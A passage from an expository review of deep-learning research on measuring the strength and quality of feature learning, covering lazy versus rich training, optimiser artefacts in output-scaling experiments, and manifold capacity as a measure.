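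It is unclear from the wording whether the test error changed. Göring and colleagues write that both the strength and "the learning curves" became indistinguishable for true and shuffled labels. If the learning curves are of test error, the scaled network had stopped generalising, and strength and generalisation had changed together. But their next sentence and the figure caption describe the test error as unaffected.

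The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a change in training settings can alter the kernel measure without affecting generalisation. It does not show that a network can be lazy and still beat its kernel. The strength and quality of feature learning can't be fully independent, because a network whose kernel never changes has a feature-learning gap of about zero, apart from the effects of finite width and incomplete training. Some kernel change is necessary for a gap, but a large change does not guarantee one.

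### A ranking that depends on the optimiser

The same mistake can reverse a comparison between lazy and rich networks. Kanoh and Sugiyama (2021) showed this with RMSProp in *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network*. Like Adam, RMSProp divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. They scaled the output by α and divided the loss by α², as Chizat and colleagues had done, so the gradient shrinks as 1/α. RMSProp cancels that factor, so the weights move equally fast at every α, and the output changes faster as α grows.

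As with AdamW, the cancellation stops once the gradients are smaller than the tiny constant ϵ, and the method then behaves like plain gradient descent. A sweep over α can therefore include both behaviours without the experimenter noticing.

Kanoh and Sugiyama correct the optimiser by multiplying the gradient by α before computing its recent size. Each step then shrinks as 1/α, which matches the rule for lazy networks under Adam. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 10,000 MNIST digits for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 1. Accuracy was better at small α with the original optimiser, which suggests that rich training is better, but at large α with the corrected one, which suggests that lazy training is better.

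The corrected ranking is also misleading, because both rankings reflect which values of α happen to suit a learning rate of 1. As long as ϵ is negligible, the two optimisers differ only by a factor of α in the learning rate, so they would reach the same accuracies if the rate were tuned separately at each α. Kanoh and Sugiyama warn that some of Geiger and colleagues' published results may be affected, since those experiments also combined output scaling with an adaptive optimiser.

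### A measure need not predict generalisation

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the paper by Göring and colleagues, argue in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that a measure of strength can be useful even if strength does not predict generalisation. Testing whether rich training improves a network requires a measure of richness that does not already include the network's accuracy, because otherwise the answer is true by definition.

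Göring and colleagues use altered MNIST digits to show that strong feature learning can pick up the wrong feature. In the training images, the first ten pixels encode the correct label, and in the test images they encode a random one. A fully trained network learned to rely on those pixels and generalised poorly. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better.

In very rich training, the last hidden layer uses only as many directions as the network has outputs. Göring and colleagues' own measure compares this layer's kernel with an ideal kernel built from the outputs alone, and runs from 0 (richest) to 1. It takes far less computation than the tangent kernel. All the networks in the table fitted at least 99.5% of their training examples.

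| Network and data | Training | Test accuracy (%) | Measure (0 = richest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | True labels | 95.0 | 0.031 |
| | 10% of labels shuffled | 66.1 | 0.042 |
| | All labels shuffled | 9.5 | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Learning rate 0.005 | 66.3 | 0.053 |
| | Learning rate 0.05 | 78.3 | 0.025 |
| | Learning rate 0.2 | 74.5 | 0.039 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 21.7 | 0.66 |
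| | With batch normalisation | 72.0 | 0.073 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | All layers | 99.1 | 0.043 |
| | Last layer only | 96.8 | 0.51 |

Shuffling the labels barely changes the measure, so it fails Göring and colleagues' test, as Nam and colleagues intended. But when only the learning rate varies, the measure ranks the three networks in the same order as test accuracy does. Strength can therefore be informative within one dataset and architecture, even though it means little across datasets.

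Nam and colleagues also tested whether their measure follows the output scale. They divided the targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, which has a similar effect to multiplying the output by these factors. The measure rose from 0.049 to 0.11 and then 0.56, as it should if the networks became lazier, while test accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.4% and then 88.3%. The similarity between the initial and final kernels of the last hidden layer showed no such trend, at 0.068, 0.041 and 0.052.

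Göring and colleagues treat this as evidence against the similarity measure. But values this low mean that the kernel changed almost completely in all three runs, so perhaps none of these networks was lazy in the sense of keeping its initial kernel. The two measures may describe different things, one the distance from the starting point and the other how far the final features have condensed.

### Too much feature learning on CIFAR-100

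If the strength of feature learning and its benefit are separate, the benefit may peak at a moderate strength. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* tests this by varying the output multiplier and learning rate jointly. The researchers trained a VGG-19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-100 photographs, using three random seeds per setting. They discarded every setting in which any seed failed to reach 99% training accuracy, which removes networks still on a plateau.

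In all four networks, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate multiplier. In one of them, the best accuracy at the default multiplier of 1 was 53.57%, even after tuning the learning rate, compared with 59.76% at a multiplier of 1/16, which makes training richer. Choosing the right multiplier helped more on harder tasks. The researchers varied the difficulty by generating dog pictures with 32, 64 or 128 degrees of freedom.

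Their explanation concerns the start of training, when the units in a very rich network with one hidden layer turn towards directions set by the training examples before the loss falls much. The researchers derived an error bound for telling two Gaussian clusters apart, with one term for units that align too closely with the training sample and another for overfitting. The first term is large for very rich networks and the second is large for lazy ones, so the bound is lowest in between. The theorem assumes that training examples of the same class point in similar directions and those of different classes in opposite ones, which isn't true of photographs.

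### Manifold capacity

Another response to Göring and colleagues' criticism is to measure how well the features separate the classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes manifold capacity for this. The activations that a class's images produce in the last hidden layer form a cloud of points, which the paper calls a manifold. As in the measurements of features during grokking, the clouds are randomly projected onto fewer dimensions to find the smallest number at which a linear rule still separates the classes, here divided at random into two groups. Capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions. Ten classes that need 20 dimensions have a capacity of 0.5, and if training reduces the 20 dimensions to 10, the capacity rises to 1.

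Capacity also has an approximate formula,

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is its effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10 the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4. Two networks can therefore reach the same capacity in different ways. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, moderately rich networks shrank both quantities, while very rich ones accepted a larger radius in exchange for a smaller dimension.

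Chou and colleagues support capacity as a measure of richness with experiments and a theorem. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an output scale in the style of Chizat and colleagues, and capacity rose as training became richer. In networks with one hidden layer that classified random clouds of points, capacity distinguished output scales better than accuracy, weight change or the alignment of the kernel with the labels did. Chou and colleagues also proved that, for the single large gradient step that Ba and colleagues analysed, capacity increases with the learning rate and test accuracy increases with capacity.

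This evidence can't fully separate the strength of feature learning from its quality, because richer training also improved classification in all these settings. If the lazy VGG-11 runs were as incompletely trained as those of Chizat and colleagues, part of their low capacity reflects slow optimisation. Capacity also uses the class labels of test images, so it is closer to a measure of quality. A network trained on shuffled labels should have low capacity, as Göring and colleagues ask, but capacity then doesn't meet Nam and colleagues' requirement that the measure be independent of performance.

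Two other experiments do distinguish how much networks change from the final result. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Networks whose initial weight matrix had a low rank gained more capacity during training than those with a high-rank start, but they had started lower, so both kinds ended at about the same capacity. Ranking them by the amount of feature learning would therefore suggest a difference in quality that did not exist at the end of training.

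The other experiment used CIFAR-100 images to fit a new linear classifier to the last-layer features of networks trained on CIFAR-10. As training became richer, accuracy kept improving on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at first, then dropped drastically, so the networks with the best features for CIFAR-10 had some of the worst for CIFAR-100. A feature-learning gap measured on the training task therefore does not carry over to other uses of the network.
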